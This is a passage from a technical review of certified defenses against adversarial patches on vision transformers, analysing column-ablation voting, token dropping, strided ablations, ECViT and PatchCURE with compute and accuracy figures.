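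Pretraining doesn't match column ablation exactly, because the visible tiles are scattered over the whole image instead of forming a strip. He et al. also tried removing large blocks, which lowered accuracy after fine-tuning from 84.9% to 82.8% at the same 75% masking. But they tested on complete images, so the result doesn't show which pattern is best for a network that will classify strips.

In *ViP* (2022), Li, Zhang and Xie kept the 30-epoch recipe for training the base classifier on column ablations but replaced Salman and colleagues' DeiT weights with those of a masked autoencoder of the same size. The table lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches, for these two defenses and ECViT, all using ViT-B.

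| Strip width | Salman and colleagues | ViP | ECViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 pixels | 69.3% / 38.3% | 70.4% / 40.3% | 73.5% / 40.7% |
| 25 pixels | 71.1% / 38.8% | 72.5% / 40.9% | 75.3% / 40.8% |
| 37 pixels | 73.2% / 38.2% | 75.8% / 40.4% | 78.6% / 41.7% |

The new weights raise certified accuracy by about two points at every width. They raise clean accuracy by 1.1 points with 19-pixel strips and 2.6 points with 37-pixel strips. Some of the 2.6-point gain may come from the fine-tuning, since ViP appears to have trained a separate network for each width, while Salman and colleagues used the network trained on 19-pixel strips for every width. ViP certifies nearly as many images as ECViT with a quarter of the fine-tuning epochs, but its clean accuracy is about three points lower.

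The masked autoencoder is also a better classifier in general, with 83.7% accuracy on complete images compared with 81.9% for DeiT. This alone could account for a two-point gain. Another experiment in *ViP* suggests that the pretraining helps with missing content in particular. It tests a defense that only detects attacks. The defense slides a square mask over the image and raises an alarm if the masked copies receive different labels. The networks were not fine-tuned on masked images, and an image counted as certified if all its masked copies received the correct label.

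| Training of ViT-B | Complete images | Certified, masks of 2×2 tiles | Certified, masks of 8×8 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | 81.8% | 72.0% | 37.1% |
| DeiT | 81.9% | 75.0% | 48.4% |
| Masked autoencoder | 83.7% | 77.7% | 53.4% |

The masked autoencoder leads DeiT by 1.8 points on complete images and by 5.0 points when an 8×8 mask hides a third of the image. The original transformer and DeiT are equally accurate on complete images, but DeiT certifies 11.3 points more with the largest masks. How a network is trained can therefore matter a great deal for masked images even when it makes no difference to ordinary accuracy. The masked autoencoder's benefit is smaller in column voting, possibly because fine-tuning on ablations gives DeiT much of the ability that the masked autoencoder already has.

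Li and colleagues then doubled training from 30 to 60 epochs, which raised certified accuracy with 19-pixel strips from 40.3% to 41.4%, with no sign of the overfitting that affected the ResNets. They also trained a larger masked autoencoder, ViT-Large, which certified 45.4% of images against 32-pixel patches, compared with 39.6% for ViT-B under the same conditions. Both results use only every fifth strip, so they may be somewhat too high if the strips wrap around the edge of the image. The gain from the larger network is still much greater than the gain from changing the pretraining.

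### Newer pretrained networks

This way of training base classifiers has changed little since 2022. In *MRCert*, from October 2026, the voting defense VOT still uses masked autoencoder weights, 19-pixel strips and the fine-tuning settings of Salman and colleagues. VOT's accuracy is close to that of ViP after 60 epochs of training.

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use newer pretrained networks, such as DINOv2, DINOv3 or CLIP, as base classifiers for column ablations. These models were trained on far larger image collections than ImageNet, and nobody seems to have measured whether that helps them recognize an object from a narrow strip.

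## Dropping masked tokens and what it saves

Better training raises accuracy, but the base classifier still has to run 224 times per image. On Salman and colleagues' A100 graphics processor, ViT-B takes 0.95 seconds to process 1,024 unmasked images, so 224 passes would take 213 seconds. Most of that time would be spent processing black pixels, because a 19-pixel strip leaves at least 154 of the 196 tiles completely masked. Token dropping removes the tokens of those tiles before the first attention layer, and the published time with it is 31.5 seconds.

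### The procedure

The pseudocode of Salman and colleagues takes as input an ablation and its mask, a grid with a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each masked pixel.

1. Start with an empty set of tokens.
2. Go through the 14 × 14 tiles. If the mask has at least one 1 inside a tile, convert the tile into a token, add the vector for its position and put the token in the set. Otherwise skip the tile.
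3. Pass the set through the attention layers and return the predicted class.

The smoothed classifier runs this procedure on each ablation and records one vote for the predicted class. The margin test uses the same votes, so certification requires no further passes through the network.

Each token has to keep the position of its tile in the full image. If a program numbered the surviving tokens from 1 to 28, the network would treat every strip as coming from the same part of the image. The class token also has to stay, because the final scores come from it. *PatchDropout*, which reduces the compute needed for training by dropping random tiles of ordinary images, follows the same two rules.

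The second step keeps a tile if at least one of its pixels is visible. In their work on missingness bias, Jain and colleagues used the opposite rule and dropped a token if any part of its tile was meant to be removed, because they wanted no trace of the removed region to influence the prediction. That rule would ruin a defense with 19-pixel strips, because a strip of this width contains a complete column of tiles at only four of the 16 possible offsets between strip and tile grid. At the other 12 offsets, every tile is at least partly masked, so 168 of the 224 ablations would have no image tokens left.

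### Why the output changes but accuracy hardly does

Dropping a blank token isn't the same calculation as keeping it. In the first attention layer, let α be the share of a token's attention weight that goes to the tokens the defense would keep. If all tokens are present, the layer computes

α · (average over the kept tokens) + (1 − α) · (average over the blank tokens)

where both averages are weighted averages of the tokens' values. Dropping the blanks removes the second term and sets α to 1. The kept tokens retain their weights relative to one another, but the result is different unless α was already 1 or the two averages happened to agree.

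The difference grows in later layers because blank tokens also attend to the visible strip in the first layer. From the second layer on, they carry information about the strip that other tokens can use. A network that keeps all its tokens therefore has at least 154 additional vectors to store intermediate results.

Dropping the masked tokens removes no information about the image, because every blank tile has the same known content and the positions of the remaining tokens show where the strip is. Salman and colleagues compared the accuracy of vision transformers on ablations with and without token dropping, and found no substantial loss on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

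Fine-tuning on ablations probably helps, because it teaches the network to give blank tokens little weight. Without such training, token dropping made a noticeable difference to the ViT-S that Jain and colleagues tested.

A network can classify the same share of ablations correctly with and without token dropping, yet vote differently on particular strips. A certificate computed with token dropping therefore applies only to a classifier that also drops tokens.

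Token dropping also makes the fill color irrelevant wherever the mask covers whole tiles. Jain and colleagues tested this using eight fill colors with LIME, which scores regions of an image by removing them and observing the predictions. For ResNet-50, the regions LIME ranked most important agreed across colors only slightly more than randomly chosen regions would. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, those regions were always identical because the fill never entered the network. In a column ablation, some fill enters because the tiles at the edges of the strip are partly black.

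### Counting the remaining tokens

The number of tokens depends on where the strip falls relative to the tiles. A strip of width b that starts o pixels into a tile column touches

⌈(o + b)/16⌉

tile columns. With b = 19, this is two columns for the 14 offsets from 0 to 13, and three for offsets 14 and 15. Each column has 14 tiles, so an ablation leaves 28 or 42 image tokens, plus the class token.

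The average follows from the count that gave Δ for adversarial patches. A tile column is 16 pixels wide, so b + 15 of the 224 strips touch it. There are 14 tile columns, and the average number of columns per strip is therefore

14 × (b + 15)/224 = (b + 15)/16

For b = 19 this is 2.125. Strips that wrap around the edge follow the same pattern because 224 is a multiple of 16.

Salman and colleagues give the number of remaining tokens as hb/p², where h is the image height, b the strip width and p the side of a tile. For a 19-pixel strip and 16-pixel tiles, this gives 1.19 tile columns and 16.6 image tokens. The true average is 29.75 tokens, because a strip barely wider than a tile nearly always straddles two columns. The expression is legitimate as part of an asymptotic formula, and it becomes accurate for strips much wider than a tile.

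Chen and colleagues use the same expression and conclude that the computation falls to b/w of the original, where w is the image width. For 19-pixel strips this would be a 12-fold saving, but the exact count gives a 6.4-fold saving.

The tile grid also means that wider strips require relatively little extra computation. Doubling the width from 19 to 38 pixels raises the average number of image tokens by only 56%, because some of the tokens come from partly masked tiles that the defense has to process at either width.

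### From tokens to computation

Salman and colleagues divide a transformer's computation into two kinds of operation. Attention compares every token with every other, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the token count N and in proportion to the token length d. The fully connected operations multiply each token separately by learned matrices, and the compute they need grows in proportion to N and with the square of d.

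Filling in the constants for a standard vision transformer shows which kind matters here. Each layer multiplies every token by four d × d matrices, three for the query, key and value and one to combine the results. The small network that follows expands the token to length 4d and shrinks it back, which costs another 8d² multiplications per token. Attention computes N² comparison scores and N² weighted contributions, each at a cost of d. One layer therefore needs about

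12Nd² + 2N²d

multiplications. The two terms are equal when N = 6d, which is 4,608 tokens for ViT-B. An ordinary image has 197, far below that point.

The table gives the multiplications in one layer of ViT-B, where d = 768.

| Operation | All 197 tokens | 29 tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,394 million | 205 million | 6.8-fold |
| Attention | 60 million | 1.3 million | 46-fold |
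| Total | 1,454 million | 207 million | 7.0-fold |

The 46-fold saving in attention has almost no effect on the total, because attention accounts for only 4% of the work to begin with. Its share is larger in smaller models such as ViT-T (d = 192), where it makes up about 15% of the work on a complete image, so dropping tokens saves correspondingly more.

Twelve such layers take 17.4 billion multiplications. *PatchDropout* reports 17.58 billion for all of DeiT-B, which has the same architecture as ViT-B, but that figure includes encoding the tiles and computing the class scores. In its measurements on 224×224 images, compute fell almost exactly in proportion to the number of tokens, to 50% with half of them and 10% with a tenth. On 896×896 images, which have 16 times as many tiles, a quarter of the tokens needed only 18% of the compute, because the quadratic term is significant at that size.

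Encoding blank tiles before dropping them slightly reduces the saving. Salman and colleagues describe encoding all 196 tiles and then discarding the blank ones, while their pseudocode encodes only the tiles it keeps. Both methods give the same prediction, but encoding every tile adds about 5% to the computation for a ViT-B ablation with 29 tokens and reduces the overall saving from 7.0-fold to about 6.8-fold.

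If every ablation has 29 tokens instead of 197, then 224 ablations take as much computation as 224 × 29/197 ≈ 33 ordinary passes. This agrees well with the published measurements of 31.5 seconds for the smoothed ViT-B and 0.95 seconds for one ordinary pass, a ratio of 33.

The exact average is slightly higher, since 28 of the 224 ablations have 43 tokens. All the ablations of one image have 6,888 tokens in total, about the same number as 35 complete images.

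### Jumps in the published times

The times that Salman and colleagues list for 1,024 images rise in jumps as the strip widens, and the jumps come at different widths for different models. The times therefore don't follow the average token count, which rises smoothly with strip width. The token counts in the table include the class token.

| Strip width | Tile columns touched | Average tokens | ViT-T | ViT-S | ViT-B |
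|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 pixels | 2 at 14 offsets, 3 at 2 | 30.75 | 6.8 s | 14.0 s | 31.5 s |
| 25 pixels | 2 at 8 offsets, 3 at 8 | 36 | 6.8 s | 20.6 s | 31.5 s |
| 37 pixels | 3 at 12 offsets, 4 at 4 | 46.5 | 12.6 s | 20.6 s | 58.7 s |

Widening the strips from 19 to 25 pixels makes ViT-S take 47% longer but doesn't slow the other two models. Widening them further to 37 pixels adds no time for ViT-S but almost doubles the time for the other two.

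The most likely explanation is that the experimenters timed a single strip position for each model and width and multiplied the result by 224. Going from two tile columns to three raises the token count by 48%, from 29 to 43, which matches the jump in time for ViT-S. Going from two columns to four nearly doubles the token count, which roughly matches the jumps for ViT-T and ViT-B. All of these column counts are possible at the width in question, so different starting positions for the strip could explain the differences between models. The paper's other times, including the one for the smoothed ResNet-50, also look like multiples of the time for a single pass.

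On this reading, the table is misleading about how much time wider strips add. A straight line through ViT-B's times for two and four tile columns gives averages over all strip positions of about 33, 38 and 49 seconds for strips 19, 25 and 37 pixels wide. Widening the strips from 19 to 25 pixels would then add 15% to the time, although the published figures suggest no increase. Widening them from 19 to 37 pixels would add 46%, instead of the published 86%.

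Chen and colleagues report that their plain ViT-B takes 136.75 seconds at all three widths, as expected for a network that keeps every token. Their ECViT-B takes 16.6, 22.7 and 40.5 seconds, but it also processes several strips in one pass, so these figures don't isolate the effect of dropping tokens.

The saving is much smaller when the mask hides less of the image. The attack detector in *ViP* can drop only four of 196 tokens with a mask of 2×2 tiles, and a third of the tokens with a mask of 8×8 tiles.

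A block ablation that keeps a square 75 pixels wide hides most of the image. The square touches five or six tile columns and as many rows, which leaves 25 to 36 image tokens, about as many as a 19-pixel strip. Salman and colleagues measured a 4.85-fold speedup for ViT-S at this size, somewhat less than the sixfold saving expected from the average token count. But an image has 50,176 block ablations, so even with token dropping, a full set would take about as much computation as 8,000 ordinary passes.

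### Speed compared with convolutional networks

The table shows how many times faster each smoothed transformer was than each smoothed ResNet in Salman and colleagues' experiments, which used 19-pixel strips and all 224 ablations.

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WRN-101-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 5.85 | 21.96 | 101.99 |
| ViT-S | 2.85 | 10.68 | 49.62 |
| ViT-B | 1.26 | 4.75 | 22.04 |

Between networks of similar size, the speedup ranges from about 6 times for the smallest pair to 22 times for the largest. ViT-B is slightly faster than ResNet-18, even though it has seven times as many parameters.

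Token dropping accounts for only part of these differences, because the networks also run at different speeds on complete images. WRN-101-2 takes 3.1 seconds to process 1,024 complete images and ViT-B takes 0.95 seconds, so ViT-B is 3.3 times as fast without token dropping. Token dropping multiplies this speedup by about 6.8, which gives the factor of 22. ViT-B is slower than ResNet-50 by a factor of 1.4 on complete images, but 4.75 times as fast with token dropping.

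The speed of ViT-S relative to ResNet-50 before token dropping depends on the hardware and software. Salman and colleagues found ViT-S 1.7 times as fast on complete images, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it took 26% longer with all its tokens. With Chen and colleagues' timings as the starting point, token dropping would make ViT-S about five times as fast as ResNet-50 instead of 11 times. The saving from token dropping itself should carry over better to other machines because it follows from the token count.

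A standard convolutional network runs no faster on a masked image, because it slides its filters over the whole grid and multiplying a weight by zero takes as long as multiplying it by any other number. The masked area also stops being zero after the first few layers, because the network adds learned constants. Salman and colleagues list the same 149.5 seconds for ResNet-50 at strip widths of 19, 25 and 37 pixels. Sparse convolutions would avoid the unnecessary work, but these networks don't use them.

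Cropping the image to the unmasked strip is a simpler way to save time and deserves a test. ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions at the end, so it can accept images of other sizes and could classify the strip as a picture 19 pixels wide and 224 high. Based on its layer dimensions, the network would then compute between 7 and 11 times fewer positions at every stage, a saving similar to that of token dropping. Cropping would remove information about where the strip was in the image, which might reduce accuracy, but the proof would still hold. Salman and colleagues timed their ResNets on full-size ablations and report no cropped version, so their speedups compare a transformer that skips the masked area with convolutional networks that process it.

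### Cheaper training

Dropping tokens also speeds up training, because the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, skips them too. Salman and colleagues timed complete training steps on batches of 128 ablations and found the transformers much faster than the ResNets, even with considerably wider strips. Li and colleagues also dropped fully masked tokens during fine-tuning and certification.

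In training, each image contributes one random strip per epoch instead of 224. An epoch on 19-pixel strips therefore needs less than a sixth of the computation of an epoch on complete images, and the usual 30 epochs need about as much as five epochs on complete images. Training on 37-pixel strips would take about 50% more computation than training on 19-pixel strips. These estimates cover only the work inside the transformer and leave out loading, cropping and recoloring, which every image still needs.

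In *PatchDropout*, training DeiT-B on complete images took 21 gigabytes of memory. Training with a fifth of the tokens took 22% of that amount, and training with a tenth took 14%. A 19-pixel strip leaves 15% of the image tokens on average, which is between those two fractions. A defender could use the freed memory for larger batches or a larger network.

*PatchDropout* discards real image content during training and then tests the network on complete images, so accuracy falls when few tokens remain. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.17 percentage points with half of the tokens but by 7.3 points with a tenth. When training on column ablations, dropping masked tokens removes no further image content, because the pixels are already masked before the program selects any tokens.

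### Batches with unequal token counts

Graphics processors work most efficiently when every item in a batch has the same number of tokens. Column ablations can differ in length, with some having 29 tokens and others 43, but a defender can handle this in several ways.

When there are many images to classify, the program can avoid wasted work by taking the same strip from all of them at once, so that every item in the batch has the same length. With a single image, it can avoid wasted work by sorting the 224 ablations into two groups, 196 with 29 tokens each and 28 with 43 tokens each.

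Random training strips are harder to batch because each image has its own strip position. Jain and colleagues' code pads the shorter token sets with dummy tokens and masks the attention layers so that real tokens give the dummies no weight. The predictions don't change, but the dummies still take up computation. If the program padded every 19-pixel ablation to 43 tokens, it would process 40% more tokens than necessary. Using one random strip position for the whole batch would avoid the padding but reduce the variety within each training step.

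The problem disappears when the strip's width is one more than a multiple of 16, because the strip then touches the same number of tile columns at every offset. A 17-pixel strip always touches two columns, and a 33-pixel strip always touches three. The main ImageNet results include neither width, but certified accuracy changed so little between 19 and 37 pixels that 33 would probably do about as well as nearby widths.

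### Pruning by estimated importance

Many other methods speed up vision transformers by removing tokens, but most choose which tokens to remove based on the image. *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on three of these methods. A-ViT adds up a score for each token across layers and stops processing the token when the total passes a threshold. ATS samples tokens according to the class token's attention to them. AdaViT trains small decision networks that switch off tokens and parts of layers.

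An attacker can manipulate all three methods, because the tokens they keep depend on the image's pixels. One attack, SlowFormer, trains a single adversarial patch, for example 64×64 pixels, that makes the network keep more tokens in any image containing it. The table shows its effect on ViT-S, which needs 4.60 billion operations per image without pruning.

| Pruning method | Operations, no attack | Operations, with patch | Share of the saving lost |
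|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 3.70 billion | 4.60 billion | 100% |
| ATS | 3.10 billion | 4.00 billion | 60% |
| AdaViT | 2.25 billion | 3.20 billion | 40% |

The patch also lowered accuracy by more than 76 percentage points in each case. Another attack, DeSparsify, makes small changes to the whole image. It undid at least as much of the saving but lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so it is harder to notice.

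Limiting the number of active tokens per layer reduces the damage. With such a limit, DeSparsify undid 5% of the saving from ATS instead of 73%, but it still undid 37% of the saving from A-ViT. Goyal and colleagues note that no existing defense guarantees an upper limit on computation under attack, and that such attacks have little or no effect on methods whose savings are fixed in advance.

Dropping masked tokens belongs in that group because the strip's position alone determines which tokens stay. Whatever the pixel values, a 19-pixel strip leaves at most 42 image tokens, and the 224 ablations of an image have 6,888 tokens in total.

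Dropping tokens by importance score also risks a wrong label. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* finds that when an attacker manipulates a tile, the transformer's attention shifts to that tile and its prediction is wrong. A pruning method that scores tokens by attention could then keep the attacker's tokens and discard those that show the object.

Pruning of this kind preserves the certificate if the program ranks only the tokens inside each strip, because an ablation the patch doesn't touch then keeps the same tokens and produces the same vote with or without the patch. If the program instead ranked the tokens of the complete image and used that ranking in every ablation, a patch could affect ablations whose strips it never touches, and the proof would fail. Even with ranking inside each strip, a 32-pixel patch could increase the computation for the ablations it touches,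 but it touches at most 50 of the 224.

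## Using fewer ablations and sharing work between them

With token dropping, a complete vote over 19-pixel-wide strips still takes about as much computation as 35 ordinary passes. Much of this work is repetitive because neighboring strips overlap by 18 pixels, so their votes are usually the same. A defender can skip most of the strips, process several together, or use strips that don't overlap.

### Taking every s-th strip

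A stride of s divides the number of passes by about s. For ViT-B with 19-pixel strips, Salman and colleagues report 31.5 seconds per 1,024 images at stride 1, 6.3 seconds at stride 5 and 3.2 seconds at stride 10. Clean accuracy falls only slightly, from 69.3% at stride 1 to 69.0% at stride 5 and 68.3% at stride 10.

At stride 10, certified accuracy is only 1.4 points lower against 32-pixel patches (36.9% instead of 38.3%), but 6.9 points lower against 23-pixel patches (36.9% instead of 43.8%). The drops differ because Δ = ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉ is rounded up. For 32-pixel patches, m + b − 1 is 50, which is divisible by both 5 and 10. For 23-pixel patches it is 41, so at stride 10 Δ rounds up from 4.1 to 5, the same value as for the larger patches.

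Counting in whole votes causes a further loss, because the lead has to exceed 2Δ by at least one vote. One vote is 0.4% of the total with 224 strips but more than 4% with 23. The table combines both effects. Each cell gives the smallest lead needed for a certificate, as a share of all votes, followed by ViT-B's certified accuracy with 19-pixel strips.

| Patch width | Stride 1 (224 strips) | Stride 5 (45 strips) | Stride 10 (23 strips) |
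|---|---|---|---|
| 23 pixels | 37.1% / 43.8% | 42.2% / 40.6% | 47.8% / 36.9% |
| 32 pixels | 45.1% / 38.3% | 46.7% / 37.7% | 47.8% / 36.9% |
| 39 pixels | 51.3% / 34.3% | 55.6% / 32.0% | 56.5% / 31.4% |

Across all nine cells, certified accuracy falls as the required lead rises, whatever the stride. The same is true of ViT-B's results with 25-pixel strips and with 37-pixel strips. So skipping strips loses very little information about the image, and nearly all of the drop in certified accuracy comes from counting votes in coarser units.

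This also explains why, as Salman and colleagues observed, certified accuracy can rise again as the stride grows. Against 32-pixel patches, a stride of 7 gives 50/7 ≈ 7.1, which rounds up to 8. The lead must then be at least 17 of 32 votes, or 53%, compared with 48% at stride 10. Judging by the table, certified accuracy would be about 33% at stride 7, lower than at stride 10 even though the defense classifies more strips.

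Rounding can change which strip width is best. At stride 1, ViT-B certifies slightly more images against 23-pixel patches with 19-pixel strips than with 37-pixel strips (43.8% and 43.0%). At stride 10, it certifies more with the wider strips (41.3% and 36.9%), because their m + b − 1 is 59 and rounding up to 60 adds only 1. A defender who knows the patch size should choose the width and stride together, so that m + b − 1 is equal to or just below a multiple of s.

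These comparisons use the strided results as published. If the strips wrap around the edge of the image, the corrected Δ lowers certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches to about 34% at stride 5 and 31.4% at stride 10. Stride 7 would then be better than stride 10, because 7 divides 224 and its result needs no correction.

Striding works with any base classifier. For the convolutional WRN-101-2, a stride of 10 cuts the time from 694.5 to 69.5 seconds but lowers certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches from 28.1% to 25.8%. WRN-101-2 still takes 22 times as long as ViT-B with the same stride, the same ratio as without striding.

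### Squares instead of strips

These reductions in computation matter far more for block ablations than for column ablations, because a complete vote takes 50,176 passes. For 75-pixel squares and a 32-pixel patch, Δ = (m + b − 1)² = 106² = 11,236, so the lead must exceed 2Δ = 22,472 votes. That is 44.8% of the total, compared with 44.6% for 19-pixel strips. Each square also shows more of the image than a strip does, 5,625 pixels compared with 4,256.

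With 4,256 visible pixels, a 32-pixel patch can touch 18.5% of the square ablations and 22.3% of the strip ablations, so squares have the advantage by exact count. The formulas in *Filtered-ViT* could suggest the opposite because they use loose upper bounds on these shares, and for the same number of visible pixels, the bound for squares is twice the bound for strips.

Testing this on ImageNet became practical only when Salman and colleagues combined token dropping with striding. The stride applies both horizontally and vertically, so a stride of 10 leaves 23 × 23 = 529 squares.

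The paper seems to underestimate the remaining computation time. It says ViT-S with 75-pixel squares and a stride of 10 is 2.8 times slower than an ordinary ResNet-50. The paper's times for a single pass give that figure if we count 224/10 = 22.4 ablations, which is the number for strips. Squares require 22.4² ≈ 502 ablations, which would make the defense about 60 times slower than the ResNet-50. The paper also says a stride of 18 gives an 18-fold speedup, but that stride reduces the number of squares from 50,176 to 169, a factor of about 300.

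In the accuracy tests, Salman and colleagues tried squares from 55 to 115 pixels wide and strides of 7, 10 and 14. With the best stride and size, ViT-B certified up to 5 percentage points fewer images with squares than with columns. They then tested one of the best sizes, 75 pixels, at every stride from 1 to 20, and even the complete set of 50,176 squares did no better than columns.

Since the required lead is almost the same, the cause must be the votes. ViT-B apparently classifies squares less accurately or less consistently than strips. One likely reason is that a full-height strip shows part of an object whenever it is at the right horizontal position, while a square must also be at the right height. In a photograph of a bird, many squares will show only sky or grass.

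A stride of 18 did about as well as the complete set, which again fits the rounding. For 75-pixel squares and a 32-pixel patch, 106/18 is 5.9, so a patch touches at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 169 squares. The lead has to be at least 73 votes, or 43.2%, slightly less than for the complete set. At strides of 7 and 14 it has to be just over 50%. But 18 doesn't divide 224, so squares that wrap around the edge would again be too close together. A patch near a corner could then touch 7 × 7 = 49 squares, so the good result at this stride would disappear.

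### Several strips in one pass

Striding discards strips. ECViT, the defense by Chen and colleagues, keeps all 224 and processes several at a time, using what its developers call isolated band unit self-attention:

1. Cut the image into adjacent strips of width b. With b = 37, seven strips are enough to cover it.
2. Collect the tokens of each strip into a separate group.
3. Send all the groups through the transformer together, but let each token attend only to tokens in its own group.
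4. Read off one vote per strip, move the cuts one pixel to the right and repeat.

After b passes, the cuts have been at every possible position and every strip has voted. The certificate requires the isolation in step 3 because, if tokens from different strips could attend to each other, a patch in one strip could change the votes of all the others in the same pass.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the method reduces the number of forward passes from w, the width of the image, to b, the width of a strip. With 37-pixel strips, that is 37 passes instead of 224. The count is right, but each of these passes does more work than an ordinary one. Most cuts between strips fall inside a column of tiles, and the network has to process those tiles twice, once with each side masked. For 37-pixel strips, an average pass handles about 280 tokens, compared with 197 for an ordinary image.

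The total number of tokens is therefore the same as if the network processed the strips separately and dropped the blank tokens. The published times agree with this. The table compares the speedup that cutting 224 ordinary passes to b would give, the speedup expected from the token count, and the speedup Chen and colleagues measured for ECViT-B over a plain ViT-B that keeps every token.

| Strip width | If each pass cost the same | From the token count | Measured |
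|---|---|---|---|
| 19 pixels | 11.8 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| 25 pixels | 9.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 37 pixels | 6.1 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The measured speedups are much closer to those expected from the token count than to those expected from the reduction in passes. At 37 pixels, ECViT is slower than expected from the token count, perhaps because 37 passes with seven strips each use 259 strips in total, 35 more than the image has.

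Xiang and colleagues estimate that ECViT with 37-pixel strips needs 920.8 billion operations per image, about 52 times the 17.6 billion of an ordinary ViT-B pass. They list the same number at this width for the defense of Salman and colleagues, which has no band attention. A direct count for ViT-B with token dropping also gives about 920 billion, if the network encodes all the tiles before it drops the blank ones. The ECViT estimate is therefore just the operation count for token dropping.

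Band attention mainly changes how the work is divided into passes. A few large passes can keep a graphics processor busier than many small ones, but putting many short ablations into one batch can have a similar effect. The size of the benefit is unclear from the timings by Xiang and colleagues, who had to write their own version of ECViT. In batches of four, ECViT processed nearly three times as many images per second as the defense of Salman and colleagues, but both took about 1.6 seconds for a single image.

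### Strips that don't overlap

ECViT duplicates work because it cuts inside tiles and repeats the pass with shifted cuts. This duplication disappears if every strip consists of whole columns of tiles and no two strips overlap. Each token then belongs to exactly one strip, and a single pass over the image processes all the strips with about as much computation as an ordinary pass.

The PatchCURE defense uses this arrangement in its fastest versions. Xiang and colleagues divide the 14 columns of tiles in ViT-B into 14 strips of one column (14×1, 16 pixels wide) or seven strips of two columns (14×2, 32 pixels wide). They call restricting attention to each strip "local attention." They report 18.1 billion operations for the 14×1 version and 17.6 billion for the 14×2 version. These counts fit a design in which each strip has its own class token, which would give 210 and 203 tokens, compared with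 197 in an ordinary ViT-B.

A defender could let these strips vote. A 32-pixel patch can touch three of the 14 narrow strips, so the winning class must lead by at least seven votes, or 50%. If only two classes receive votes, the winner needs 11 of the 14. In the results for strided columns, a 50% lead corresponds to a certified accuracy of about 35%, provided that ViT-B classifies 16-pixel strips as well as 19-pixel ones. The patch can touch two of the seven wide strips, so the lead must be at least five votes, and with only two classes the winner needs six of the seven.

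PatchCURE averages the features of all the strips before choosing a label, and uses double masking to remove the features that a patch could have reached. It doesn't use voting because that would reduce each strip to a single label and, with so few strips, let one patch control a large share of the votes.

Double masking works here on the transformer's output feature grid, so the computationally heavy part of the network runs only once. For the 14×1 version, the steps are as follows.

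1. Hide three neighboring columns of features, average the rest and compute a label with a single linear layer. Repeat this for all 12 positions of the mask. At least one of these masks covers everything a 32-pixel patch can have influenced.
2. If all 12 labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every possible second mask. If the label stays the same under all of them, return it.
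4. If no mask passes this test, return the majority label.

An image can be certified only if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks. A pair can hide up to six of the 14 narrow strips, or four of the seven wide ones, so the network must recognize the image from as few as eight narrow strips or three wide ones, but it can combine the evidence from all the visible strips.

The table shows Xiang and colleagues' results for ImageNet and 32-pixel patches. The version in the last row divides the image into 49 squares of 32×32 pixels (2×2 tiles) instead of strips.

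| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT-B | 83.7% | None | 191.7 |
| 14×1 version | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| 14×2 version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| 2×2 version | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |

The strip versions are 1% and 5% slower than the undefended network. Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from local attention. Without masking at prediction time, the 14×1 and 14×2 networks reach 77.4% and 79.4% clean accuracy, so double masking lowers it by only about one more point. Widening the strips raises clean accuracy because each token can attend to more of the image, but it lowers certified accuracy because two masks then hide more of the image. The squares are slower partly because 49 groups need 49 class tokens, which brings the total to 245 tokens.

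Xiang and colleagues also combined the same networks with PatchGuard's older method of removing suspicious features, which gave certified accuracy of 29.9% for the 14×1 version and 23.1% for the 14×2 version, with almost no gain in speed. Double masking therefore adds 17 and 21 points, and local attention alone would not have made the fast versions competitive. *MRCert*, from October 2026, still treats PatchCURE as the state of the art among masking defenses.

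Double masking also handles two 32-pixel patches better than a vote over 19-pixel strips, which then needs a nearly unanimous result. With two patches, the masks come in pairs, and the label has to be correct under every combination of four masks. Xiang and colleagues report 34.9% certified accuracy in this setting for the 2×2 version of PatchCURE.

The 14×2 version is weak against very large patches. A patch at least 66 pixels wide can touch four of its seven wide strips, and two masks that each cover four strips can hide the whole image. The corresponding threshold is 82 pixels for the 14×1 version and 94 for the vote over 19-pixel strips. In tests with patches up to 192 pixels wide, the 14×2 version was the most sensitive of the PatchCURE variants to patch size.

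The advantage over voting also depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, PatchCURE's one-pass 14×2 version certified 67.6% of images, compared with 76.4% for ECViT, but had higher clean accuracy (95.3% against 93.5%). The comparison slightly favors ECViT because it was tested against 4×4 patches, which correspond to 28×28 pixels after enlargement, while PatchCURE was tested against 32×32 patches.

### Sharing only the first layers

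PatchCURE can use local attention in only the first k layers. It runs these layers once, applies the masks to the resulting features, and then runs the remaining layers with global attention once per mask, so all the masked copies share the work of the first k layers. The table shows the 14×2 version, which has 12 layers in total, for different values of k.

| Layers with local attention | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
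|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 |
| 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |

Making only the last layer global adds 1.7 points of certified accuracy but cuts speed by 43%. As more layers become global, certified accuracy rises slowly and levels off at 47.8%, because the strip-shaped masks hide so much of the image that even a fully global network often fails. Clean accuracy gains more, mostly by the time half of the layers are global.

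The shape of the masks matters much more once all layers are global. With k = 0, the 14×1 version certifies 53.8% of images at 8.3 images per second, and the 2×2 version certifies 61.6% at 2.0 images per second. Two square masks hide at most 16% of the tiles, compared with 43% for the 14×1 version and 57% for the 14×2 version. Squares do better than columns as masks, which remove only the area inside the shape, although they did worse as ablations, which keep only that area.

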